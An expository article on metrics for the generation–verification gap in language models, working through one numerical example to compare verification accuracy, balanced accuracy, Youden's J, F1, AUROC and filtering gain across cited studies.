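# Metrics for the generation–verification gap in language models

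## Generating, verifying and the counts behind every measure

A language model can write an answer to a question, or it can judge whether an existing answer is correct. Researchers have often found that models judge answers better than they write them, and they call the difference the generation–verification gap. The gap is useful because a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones can discard the bad ones. A developer might sample a hundred solutions to a maths problem and keep only those the model judges correct, or train the next model on them. How much this helps depends on the size of the gap, but published sizes are hard to compare because research groups use the same name for different quantities.

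Here, the generator is the model that produces the answers, and the verifier is the model that judges them. Researchers call it self-verification when one model does both, and cross-verification when a second model judges the answers.

### Writing an answer and judging one

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) illustrate their generation prompt with the trivia question "Who was the first president of the United States?", followed by the word "Answer" and a blank for the model to fill. Their verification prompt repeats the question, adds a proposed answer (George Washington) and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. They measure the probability that the model assigns to (A), which they call P(True), and for some comparisons they count any value above one half as approval.

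Newer verifiers usually write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier received the problem and a full solution, reasoned step by step, and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect". *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried both yes-or-no verdicts and marks from 1 to 10. To turn a mark into an acceptance or rejection, the researcher has to set a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so any rate measured this way depends on both the verifier and the threshold.

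Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. The textbook example, which Zhou and colleagues also use, is factorisation. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares the general idea to the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it cannot, though nobody has proved it.

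A fact can't be checked by calculation, whereas a factorisation can be checked by multiplying the factors. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, such as factorisation, and from aesthetic ones, where a model prefers prose that it could not have written. They relate the factual gap to the psychological distinction between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. They also note that "Is Paris the capital of France?" requires a model to choose between two words, while "What is the capital of France?" leaves the whole vocabulary open. To test the idea, they further trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they learned to produce them, in all four model families and at both sizes.

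That is decent evidence for facts a model has only half learned. It doesn't settle the general case, because the difficulty of judging depends on which wrong answers the verifier has to reject. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". In self-verification, the wrong answers are ones the model itself rated likely enough to generate, and Kadavath and colleagues suspected that this makes them harder to catch. In their experiments, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the samples came from smaller models. Some questions have no easy check at all. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, where judging an answer raises hard economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the climate.

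### The four cells

Measuring whether a model has a gap on a given task starts with two labels for each answer. The first records whether the answer is correct, and it must come from outside the verifier. For instance, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared final answers with an answer key, but for puzzles such as Sudoku, which may have several valid solutions, they checked answers against the rules. The second label records whether the verifier accepted the answer. Since each label has two values, together they make a table of four cells.

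Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and 200 of them are correct. The verifier accepts 160 of the correct answers and 320 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

Every measure of filtering or of verification accuracy draws on these counts, usually by way of five rates.

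| Rate | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy, p | correct answers ÷ all answers | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 |
| True positive rate, t | accepted correct answers ÷ all correct answers | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate, f | accepted wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers | 320 ÷ 800 = 0.4 |
| Acceptance rate, a | pt + (1 − p)f | 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48 |
| Precision | pt ÷ a | 0.16 ÷ 0.48 = 1/3 |

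Two out of three answers this verifier accepts are wrong, even though t and f look respectable on their own. It accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, but wrong answers outnumber correct ones by four to one, so it accepts 320 wrong answers and only 160 correct ones.

Some papers instead report the complements of f and t, which add no new information. Zhou and colleagues give the true negative rate, 1 − f, which is 0.6 here, and Lu and colleagues add the false negative rate, 1 − t, which is 0.2.

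The true and false positive rates each come from a single row of the table, so they don't depend on how many correct and wrong answers the researcher includes. This let Zhou and colleagues show their verifiers four correct and four wrong answers to each problem where they could, whatever the generator's real success rate. Precision, however, depends on the mix: with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the verifier in the example would have a precision of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, even though its true and false positive rates were unchanged.

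Lu and colleagues similarly treat t and f as describing the verifier alone, base accuracy as describing the generator, and only a combined measure, such as precision minus base accuracy, as describing the two together. This is right as a first approximation, but t and f change with what the verifier has to judge. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and verifiers. They found that verifiers accepted correct answers more readily on easy problems and missed far more errors when a strong generator had made them. The values t = 0.8 and f = 0.4 therefore apply only to this verifier judging this generator's answers to these problems. A better generator would raise p, but it would probably raise f too.

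### One name for several quantities

The most literal reading of "generation–verification gap" is the verifier's accuracy minus the generator's. In the example, the verifier gives the right verdict on 640 of the 1,000 answers (160 rightly accepted, 480 rightly rejected) and the generator gets 200 right, so the gap is 64 − 20 = 44 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues' formula for a single model judging its own answers gives the same result with these rates. The gap compares performance on two different tasks, and there is no guarantee that answers will improve by 44 points. The two tasks also differ in the accuracy expected from chance alone, since blind guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right on a balanced set but hardly any capitals.

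Song and colleagues use the same phrase for the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers that the verifier accepts. In the example, accuracy rises from one fifth among all answers to one third among the accepted ones, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. Lu and colleagues call this difference verifier gain. Zhou and colleagues call it verification gain, and compute it for each problem before averaging.

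A third usage comes from work on repeated sampling, where a model answers the same question many times and a verifier picks one answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, minus the accuracy of the picked answer. This measures how often the samples include a correct answer but the verifier picks a wrong one.

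A larger filtering gain indicates a better verifier, as does a smaller selection shortfall. A perfect verifier, which accepts all 200 correct answers and nothing else, has a filtering gain of 80 points, the maximum in this example, and a selection shortfall of zero. A verifier that decides by coin toss has a filtering gain of zero, and its shortfall is the same as that of picking an answer at random.

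Saad-Falcon and colleagues accordingly present the 14.5% average reduction in the gap achieved by Weaver, their system for pooling the scores of many weak verifiers, as a success. If a better verifier did the same for the generator in the running example, Song and colleagues would record a wider gap. The difference between two accuracies follows neither pattern. In the experiments of Davidson and colleagues, it mostly closed because generation caught up, which is a sign of a better generator and is little evidence against the verifier.

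### From a comparison to a definition

An earlier term for the generation–verification gap was "generator-discriminator gap", which Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, credit to Alex Gray. "Discriminator" was their word for a verifier. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to judge whether such a summary had flaws. They measured the generator by the average quality of a single summary, and the discriminator by the quality of the summary it chose as the better of two.

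Saunders and colleagues considered plain accuracy but rejected it for two reasons that still hold. Models of different sizes wrote flawed summaries at different rates, so a discriminator's accuracy would have needed adjusting for each generator. Accuracy across answers to different questions also rewards a discriminator for noticing which questions are hard, whereas they wanted to know whether it could tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. They therefore first defined the gap as the gain from using the discriminator to select among answers. This gain was positive nearly everywhere, except where a model could not do the task at all.

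A month later Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared precision, the accuracy of answers with P(True) above one half, with base accuracy, the accuracy of all answers. The gap between the two widened with model size, over a range from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because precision depends on p as well as on the verifier.

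Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had each model choose among its own candidate answers, then subtracted the score of a randomly picked candidate from the score of the chosen one. In 54 of 56 experiments, the difference was not significantly above zero. Choosing lowered the accuracy of one small model, LLaMA-2 7B, on trivia questions from 37.1% to 20.2%.

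The headline count needs care because Jiang and colleagues made "no better at discriminating" the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data overturn it. Every gain too small or too noisy to reach significance therefore counted in its favour. The 54 include an experiment in which a larger model, LLaMA-2 70B, gained 2.2 points on school-level maths problems. It is fair to conclude from the results that gains were small in models of that period, but not that they were absent.

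Song and colleagues formally defined the generation–verification gap in December 2024. They define it as the expected quality of a generator's answers after reweighting them by the verifier's scores, minus the expected quality before. The reweighting can discard low-scoring answers or just favor high-scoring ones, and the generator and verifier can be the same model or two different models. Measuring the gap requires no retraining. Earlier studies of self-improvement often reported how much a model improved after training on its own approved answers, but Song and colleagues point out that such a model may score higher merely because it has learned the format the benchmark expects.

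### Agreement without ground truth

Some researchers measure only whether generator and verifier agree, which requires no correctness label. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of disagreement from September 2023, when ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then marked "7+8=15" as false. The simplest consistency score would be the acceptance rate, the share of its own answers that a model accepts (0.48 in the running example), but a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues therefore ask the generator at random for a correct or a deliberately wrong answer, or shuffle two options, so that the consistent verdict varies. GPT-4 was consistent about 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses many candidate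 answers, both likely and unlikely, and correlates the log-odds the model assigns to writing each one with the log-odds it assigns to approving it. Both scores measure consistency, so a model that states a falsehood and then confirms it is perfectly consistent. Accuracy can even fall as consistency rises. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to align the two sets of odds on a word-substitution task, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, while one measure of the generator's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 51.1%.

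## Verification accuracy and the effect of class imbalance

Verification accuracy is the share of a verifier's verdicts that are right, counting both accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones:

verification accuracy = pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Verification accuracy in the running example is 0.64, which is 44 points above base accuracy. A verifier could score higher without reading the answers, by rejecting all of them.

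### What the difference counts

Base accuracy is made up of the correct answers that the verifier accepts, pt, and the correct answers that it rejects, p(1 − t). When a researcher subtracts base accuracy from verification accuracy, the accepted correct answers cancel out:

accuracy difference = (1 − p)(1 − f) − p(1 − t)

The difference is therefore the number of wrong answers the verifier rejects minus the number of correct answers it rejects, divided by the total number of answers. In the example, that is (480 − 40) / 1,000, or 0.44. A generator that is usually wrong produces many wrong answers for the verifier to reject, which increases the difference.

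A verifier that rejects everything is right about all 800 wrong answers and wrong about the 200 correct ones, so its accuracy is 80%, a difference of 60 points from the generator's. In general, the difference for such a verifier is 1 − 2p, where p is the base accuracy, and it is positive whenever p is below one half. This verifier is useless because it leaves the developer with no answers, but on this measure it scores 16 points higher than the one in the example. A coin toss is right half the time whatever the mix of answers, which puts it 30 points ahead of the generator here. Accepting everything gives an accuracy of p and a difference of zero.

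How much of the 44 points reflects any skill, then? A verifier that accepts a share a of the answers at random has a difference of (1 − a)(1 − 2p). For a real verifier with the same acceptance rate, some algebra gives

accuracy difference = (1 − a)(1 − 2p) + 2p(1 − p)(t − f)

With p = 0.2 and a = 0.48, the two parts are 31.2 and 12.8 points. A verifier that rejected 52% of the answers at random would already score 31.2 points above the generator, so only the other 12.8 points come from telling correct answers from wrong ones.

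When base accuracy is above one half, the accuracy difference can instead understate how useful verification is. Suppose the generator improves until 90% of its answers are correct, while t and f stay at 0.8 and 0.4. Verification accuracy is then 78%, so the difference is minus 12 points. For this verifier, the difference is negative whenever base accuracy exceeds 75%. Filtering would still help despite the negative difference, because 94.7% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 90% of all answers.

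Davidson and colleagues use the accuracy difference (verification accuracy minus generation accuracy) for a model judging its own answers. They suggest that, with several samples per question, it measures how much the verifier improves on the generator. The formula as it stands doesn't support that reading, because a verifier that rejects every answer scores 1 − 2p, where p is the generator's accuracy, without improving on the generator.

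### Different chance levels

Even with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, chance accuracy is one half for yes-or-no verdicts and almost zero for open questions.

A model that has learned a fifth of the world's capitals and nothing about the rest would score 20% on open questions. If it were tested on equal numbers of true and false statements about capitals, it would judge the fifth it had learned perfectly and guess on the others, scoring 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. The gap would be 40 points, even though both tests draw on the same knowledge. A model that had learned no capitals would have a gap of 50 points, and one that had learned them all would have none. The scoring alone should therefore make the gap shrink as models improve.

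The chance level for generation also depends on the format of the question. Zhou and colleagues used several benchmarks, including FOLIO, a set of logic problems where the model answers yes, no or uncertain, so guessing gets a third of them right. MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, offers up to ten options, so guessing can get as few as a tenth right. Rewriting an open question as multiple choice raises the generator's score and narrows the gap, even though the model is the same.

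In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the claim that a model which generates as well as a person will discriminate worse than that person. They asked crowd workers whether answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the requirements of a task, then measured how often each model could pick the reference answer from a set of candidates. These measures use different scales, but the claim only requires comparing models with people on each task. People and models chose among the same candidates, so the chance level was the same for both. In 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generating and lost to them at choosing. This supports the claim, but it isn't evidence that a model generates better than it discriminates, which would require a common scale for the two tasks.

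Jiang and colleagues objected that the reference answer may be one the model would never write. They instead compared the candidate a model chose with a random one from the same set, which avoids this problem. The best and worst possible scores are the same for both tasks, and a model that chooses at random has an expected difference of zero. However, if the model failed to name a choice, they gave it the score of its worst candidate, so a random chooser that sometimes garbled its reply would have an expected difference below zero. They say the failure rate was often under 5%.

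*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) has a similar set-up, with a majority vote as one way of choosing an answer, but uses "verification accuracy" to mean the accuracy of the chosen answer. Readers need to check which meaning a paper uses. The verifier in the running example gets 64% of its verdicts right, but an answer chosen with its help would not necessarily be correct 64% of the time.

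### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

The simplest correction for class imbalance is to give correct and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

balanced accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

In the example this is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, contains the same information on a different scale:

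J = t − f

Here J is 0.4. J always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so both metrics rank verifiers in the same order. Neither formula contains p. A verifier whose verdicts don't depend on the answer accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its J is zero and its balanced accuracy is one half. This holds whether it rejects everything, accepts everything or decides at random.

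These measures matter just as much when most answers are correct, because plain accuracy then gives high scores to verifiers that approve too much. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer unread is right 90% of the time. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency to over-accept in language models. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found only about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

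If 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would have an accuracy of 90.7%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Its balanced accuracy would be 60.5% and its Youden's J only 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least agreeable judge that Jain and colleagues tested, accepted 83.8% of valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback. It distinguishes valid from invalid feedback better, with a J of 0.37, but its accuracy on the same mix would be about 81.5%, nine points lower than the first judge's.

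Other work has found similar leniency. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark in which models check difficult maths solutions step by step, found that Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly answered "Correct". This gave it a high true positive rate whichever model had written the solution, and that rate alone would have suggested that it was a good verifier. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images from five datasets. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and 48.5% of their verdicts were mistaken, about the same error rate as random guessing.

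Models aren't always lenient, though. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

The same result shows how much chance levels can add to a gap. GPT 5.4 could produce only 50% of those scores. Its balanced accuracy of 84% puts verification 34 points ahead of generation, but its J of 0.68 puts verification only 18 points ahead. J is fairer to compare with accuracy on open questions, because both are zero for a model that can only guess and one for a perfect model. The model that could name a fifth of the world's capitals has a J of 0.2, which matches its generation accuracy, so the spurious gap disappears. With multiple-choice questions, the generator's score also needs rescaling. On a three-option test, 60% correct is 40% of the way from chance to perfection.

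J also goes by other names. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, reports "normalized" balanced accuracy as its main result. This is J expressed as a percentage, calculated from true positive and true negative rates in which each task has equal weight.

### F1 and AUROC

The F1 score is common in papers on classification, and Lu and colleagues report it beside the accuracy and precision of their verifiers. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, which classification papers call recall. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. In terms of counts,

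F1 = 2 × accepted correct ÷ (2 × accepted correct + accepted wrong + rejected correct)

In the example, F1 is 320 ÷ (320 + 320 + 40), or 0.47. The formula leaves out the 480 wrong answers that the verifier rejected. F1 depends on p because precision does. With t and f unchanged, F1 would be 0.73 on a balanced set and 0.87 at a base accuracy of 90%.

F1 can also reward accepting everything. A verifier that does so has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.33 at a base accuracy of 20% and 0.95 at 90%. The verifier in the example scores only 0.87 at 90%, and accepting everything beats it whenever base accuracy is above two thirds. Rejecting everything always gives an F1 of zero. Plain accuracy and F1 can therefore be wrong in opposite directions. When the generator is weak, plain accuracy ranks the blind verifier that rejects most highest, while F1 always favors the one that accepts most.

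All of this assumes that "positive" means a correct answer, but some papers define it the other way round, so an F1 score is hard to interpret unless the paper states which class is positive. *When Verification Fails* (2026) treats wrong answers as the positive class. It also counts a rejection as a true positive only if the verifier identified the actual error. In its baseline run on the AIME, a maths competition for school students, 173 of the 200 answers were wrong. The verifier rejected 117 of these, but only 30 for a valid reason. Under the stricter rule, its F1 is 0.29 and its accuracy 25.5%. If every rejection of a wrong answer counted, its accuracy would be 69%, and its F1 would be 0.79 with wrong answers as the positive class or 0.40 with correct ones.

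Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, does not depend on which class is labelled positive, but it still depends on p because both F1 scores do. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance, also depends on p. In the running example kappa is 0.26, and it would be 0.40 with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to verifiers that give scores rather than verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half. The curve plots t against f at every possible threshold. If the scores carry no information, the curve follows the diagonal and the area under it is one half. The height of the curve above the diagonal at each threshold is J.

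Suppose the verifier in the example gives scores, and its t of 0.8 and f of 0.4 come from a lenient threshold. A stricter threshold accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If we plot t against f and join these two points to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines, the area under the lines (AUROC) is 0.76. If the verifier gives only verdicts, there is one point to plot, and the area equals balanced accuracy, here 0.7. AUROC doesn't depend on p, and researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold. But anyone who uses the verifier to filter answers has to choose one, and AUROC doesn't measure how well the verifier performs at that threshold.

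### Subtracting the best blind guess

Davidson and colleagues also propose a correction that keeps the class weights but changes what is subtracted. They imagine a user who proposes a wrong answer with probability α and a correct one otherwise. The corrected score is the verifier's accuracy on that mix, minus the accuracy of always guessing the commoner class:

corrected score = (1 − α)t + α(1 − f) − max(α, 1 − α)

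If only one proposal in ten is wrong, a verifier needs more than 90% accuracy to get a positive score. When α is one half, the formula reduces to balanced accuracy minus one half, which is 0.2 in the example. Davidson and colleagues used this even split in their experiments.

With α set to the generator's actual error rate of 0.8, the example gives 0.64 − 0.8, or minus 16 points. The result is negative because two thirds of the answers this verifier accepts are wrong. Rejecting every answer instead would correct 320 wrong verdicts and make 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 160 per 1,000. The negative result is a fair criticism if the goal is to maximize correct verdicts, but the verifier still has some value for filtering, since accuracy rises from a fifth among all answers to a third among those it accepts.

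This correction also shows that the plain accuracy difference uses too low a baseline when most answers are wrong. That difference subtracts base accuracy, which is what a verifier would score by accepting every answer. When most answers are correct, accepting everything is the best blind guess, and the plain difference equals Davidson and colleagues' score with α set to the generator's error rate. When most answers are wrong, a verifier would score higher by rejecting everything.

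The corrected score and its maximum still depend on α. A perfect verifier scores 0.5 on an even split but only 0.2 when 80% of the answers are wrong. Scores from different mixes are therefore not directly comparable, and they are not on the same scale as generation accuracy, where a perfect model scores 1.

The table gives each measure for the example, for the two trivial verifiers on the same answers, and for a generator with a base accuracy of 90%.

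| Measure | Example (p = 0.2) | Rejects everything | Accepts everything | Same t and f, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification accuracy | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy difference | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Corrected score, α = 1 − p | −0.16 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| F1, correct answers positive | 0.47 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Youden's J | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
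| AUROC, from verdicts alone | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

### Choosing a verifier by its J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the fullest case for J and balanced accuracy as measures of language-model judges. They focus on judges used to compare models, for example when a company wants to know which of its models breaks a safety rule more often. The judge labels each model's responses, and the share it flags is the estimated rate at which that model breaks the rule.

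The same calculation applies when a judge's acceptance rate stands in for base accuracy. The acceptance rate is pt + (1 − p)f, so it changes by J = t − f times the change in base accuracy. With the verifier in the running example, an improvement from 20% to 30% correct would raise the acceptance rate only from 48% to 52%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge also tends to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. The verifier in the running example switches from overrating to underrating at a base accuracy of two thirds.

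To test which measure works best for choosing a judge, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases. Each case had three judges with random true and false positive rates, and five models that broke a rule between 1% and 50% of the time. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the five models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Plain accuracy did much worse when violations were rare in the labelled set.

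The simulation assumes that a judge has the same t and f for every model it judges, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation. This is a serious limitation. In the maths experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. When the rates vary this much, a difference in acceptance rates may come from the judge rather than from the models, even if the judge's average J is high.

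J is also the wrong guide for some other uses. In one worked case from Collot and colleagues, the positive class is 20%, as in the running example. Judge A flags 25% of the positives and 2.5% of the negatives, while judge B flags 20% of the positives and none of the negatives. J is higher for A, at 0.225 against 0.20, and Collot and colleagues call A the better judge. That follows from their argument if the goal is to compare rates across models. But suppose the positives are correct answers and a developer wants to keep only those the judge accepts. Every answer kept would be correct with B, but only 71% would be with A. J also misses a difference in precision in the AUROC example. It is 0.4 at both thresholds, but at a base accuracy of 20%, precision is 33% at the lenient threshold and 56% at the strict one. Because J is independent of p, it is good for describing a verifier but can't predict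 what the verifier will do to a particular set of answers.

### Balancing the answers themselves

A researcher can show the verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong answers instead of correcting the formula. Plain accuracy then equals balanced accuracy. For each problem, Zhou and colleagues aimed to draw four correct and four wrong answers from the 64 that each generator produced.

An even split of correct and wrong answers isn't possible on very hard and very easy problems. If a generator solves a problem in only one of its 64 attempts, Zhou and colleagues keep the one correct answer and add seven wrong ones. If it fails only once, they use seven correct answers and the one wrong one. When all 64 answers are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to t.

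Balanced accuracy can be misleading when the share of correct answers varies across problems, because the correct answers then come mainly from easy problems and the wrong ones from hard problems. Suppose a set contains eight answers to each of two problems, with seven correct for the easy problem and one correct for the hard problem. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy problem and rejects every answer to the hard one accepts seven of the eight correct answers and one of the eight wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. Yet it doesn't distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same problem. If each problem had four correct and four wrong answers, the same verifier's balanced accuracy would be 50%.

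Zhou and colleagues faced a related difficulty in comparing generators, because strong generators produce more correct answers than weak ones, and on different problems. To measure t, they kept only problems that every generator had solved at least once, drew one correct answer per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. They measured the true negative rate in the same way, using one wrong answer per problem. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results for t exclude problems that the weakest generators never solve, and the results for f exclude problems that the strongest never fail.

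On hard natural-language reasoning problems, the verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 50%, meaning that they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. The case studies suggest that one cause is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. Plain accuracy could have hidden this result, because if most of the answers were wrong, such a verifier could still get most of its verdicts right by rejecting a lot.

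### The choice of wrong answers

Balancing the sample or the formula still leaves open which wrong answers to show the verifier. A balanced test on the capital of France is trivial if the wrong answer is "Banana" rather than "London". Davidson and colleagues therefore include the source of wrong answers in their definition of verification accuracy.

West and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the correct summary of news articles in the XSUM dataset from a set of candidates. It was right 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were about something else entirely, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained accurate on both versions. Results from the easy version alone would show a large advantage for verification, which might disappear on the hard version.

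A mixture of easy and hard candidates can also hide a complete failure on the hard ones. In the running example, the verifier accepts 320 of 800 wrong answers. Perhaps 400 of the wrong answers are absurd and it rejects them all, while the 320 it accepts are among the 400 plausible ones. Its false positive rate on the plausible answers is then 0.8, the same as its true positive rate. Its J is therefore zero when the absurd answers are excluded, even though it is 0.4 for the whole set.

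Taking the wrong answers from the generator itself avoids arbitrary choices and matches how a developer would use the verifier, but it makes the test different for each generator. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from one generator and 17% of those from the other. If its true positive rate were 0.9 with both generators, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07 with no change in the verifier or the class balance.

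## Improvement after discarding rejected answers

The filtering gain is the accuracy of the answers a verifier keeps minus base accuracy, so it measures how much filtering improves the answers. Song and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues don't all average it in the same way, and the same verdicts can give a gain of 17 points with one averaging method and zero with another.

### From scores to a gain

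Song and colleagues measure the gap in four steps:

1. The generator writes many answers to each problem (128 in their experiments).
2. The verifier gives each answer a score.
3. A rule turns the scores into weights, which the researcher rescales to sum to one within each problem.
4. The researcher computes the weighted average quality of the answers to each problem, averages this over the problems, and subtracts the average quality without weights.

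Quality can be any numerical measure. In the maths experiments it was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so average quality equalled accuracy.

Filtering, the simplest weighting rule, gives equal weight to answers that score at or above a threshold and no weight to the rest. A softer rule increases the weight exponentially with the score, which corresponds to a common form of reinforcement learning. The choice of rule affects accuracy even when the verifier's verdicts are the same. If each accepted answer in the running example counts three times as much as a rejected one, accuracy rises from 20% to 26.5%, about half the improvement from discarding the rejected answers.

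Researchers can also set the threshold in two ways. A fixed threshold is a single score, such as 8 out of 10, that applies to every problem. A quantile threshold keeps a set fraction of the highest-scoring answers, so a threshold at the 0.8 quantile keeps about the top fifth. If researchers rank the answers to each problem separately, the 0.8 quantile keeps about 26 of 128 answers per problem, however good or bad they are, whereas a fixed threshold might keep a hundred answers to one problem and none to another.

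Adding two marks to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so quantile filtering is unaffected by a verifier that is equally generous to every answer. But it can't separate answers with the same score. When Song and colleagues asked models for marks from 1 to 10, the most common mark was 10 for every model. If 40% of the answers to a problem get full marks, the 0.8 quantile is 10, and the filter keeps all 40% instead of 20%.

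The threshold for these marks was fixed at 8. For another method, where the score was the probability of the word "Correct" relative to "Incorrect", the threshold was the 0.8 quantile. These thresholds were chosen because they gave the largest gains, so the published gaps reflect each method's best setting.

### The gain from yes-or-no verdicts

When the verifier only accepts or rejects, filtering raises accuracy from p to the precision, pt/a. The gain is therefore

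pt/a − p = p(t − a)/a

Since a = pt + (1 − p)f, the difference t − a equals (1 − p)(t − f), which gives

filtering gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / a

In the running example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.48, or 13.3 percentage points.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the gain zero, even with a perfect verifier, at p = 0, where there are no correct answers to keep, and at p = 1, where there are no wrong ones to discard. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, the gain is 13.3 percentage points at a base accuracy of 20%, peaks at about 17.2 points near 41%, and falls to 4.7 points at 90%. Song and colleagues note that no verifier can improve a 99% accurate generator by more than one point, so they also report a relative gap, which is the gap divided by the room left for improvement.

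The factor p(1 − p) may also help explain why the gap shrank when they repeatedly trained models on the models' own approved answers. They trained four Qwen-1.5 models this way for several rounds on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and measured the gap after each round. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also measured pass@k, which rose for small k but fell for large k. They suggest that the model had settled on wrong answers to some problems. If training pushes p towards 1 on some problems and towards 0 on others, p(1 − p) shrinks on all of them, and the gain disappears even if the verifier is as good as before.

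The second factor, t − f, is Youden's J, and it determines the sign of the gain. A verifier that accepts wrong answers more readily than correct ones lowers accuracy. Song and colleagues note that a small labelled set is enough to detect this problem and reverse the weights. In the yes-or-no case, reversing the weights means keeping the answers the verifier rejects. For scores in general, the gain on a problem is the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. It is positive whenever better answers to that problem tend to get more weight.

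The gain is divided by the acceptance rate a, so when two thresholds have the same J, the stricter one gains more. In the AUROC example, the strict threshold (t = 0.5, f = 0.1) has the same J as the lenient one. At a base accuracy of 20%, the strict threshold accepts only 18% of the answers and gains 35.6 points, while the lenient one gains 13.3.

What matters for a given p is really the ratio of t to f. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by f gives

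filtering gain = p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 − p + pL)

where L = t/f is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. L is 2 in the running example. It would also be 2 for a verifier that accepted 10% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so that verifier would have the same gain of 13.3 points. But it would keep only 60 answers out of 1,000 instead of 480. The filtering gain doesn't include the cost of the answers thrown away, which is considerable if each one took a lot of computation to produce.

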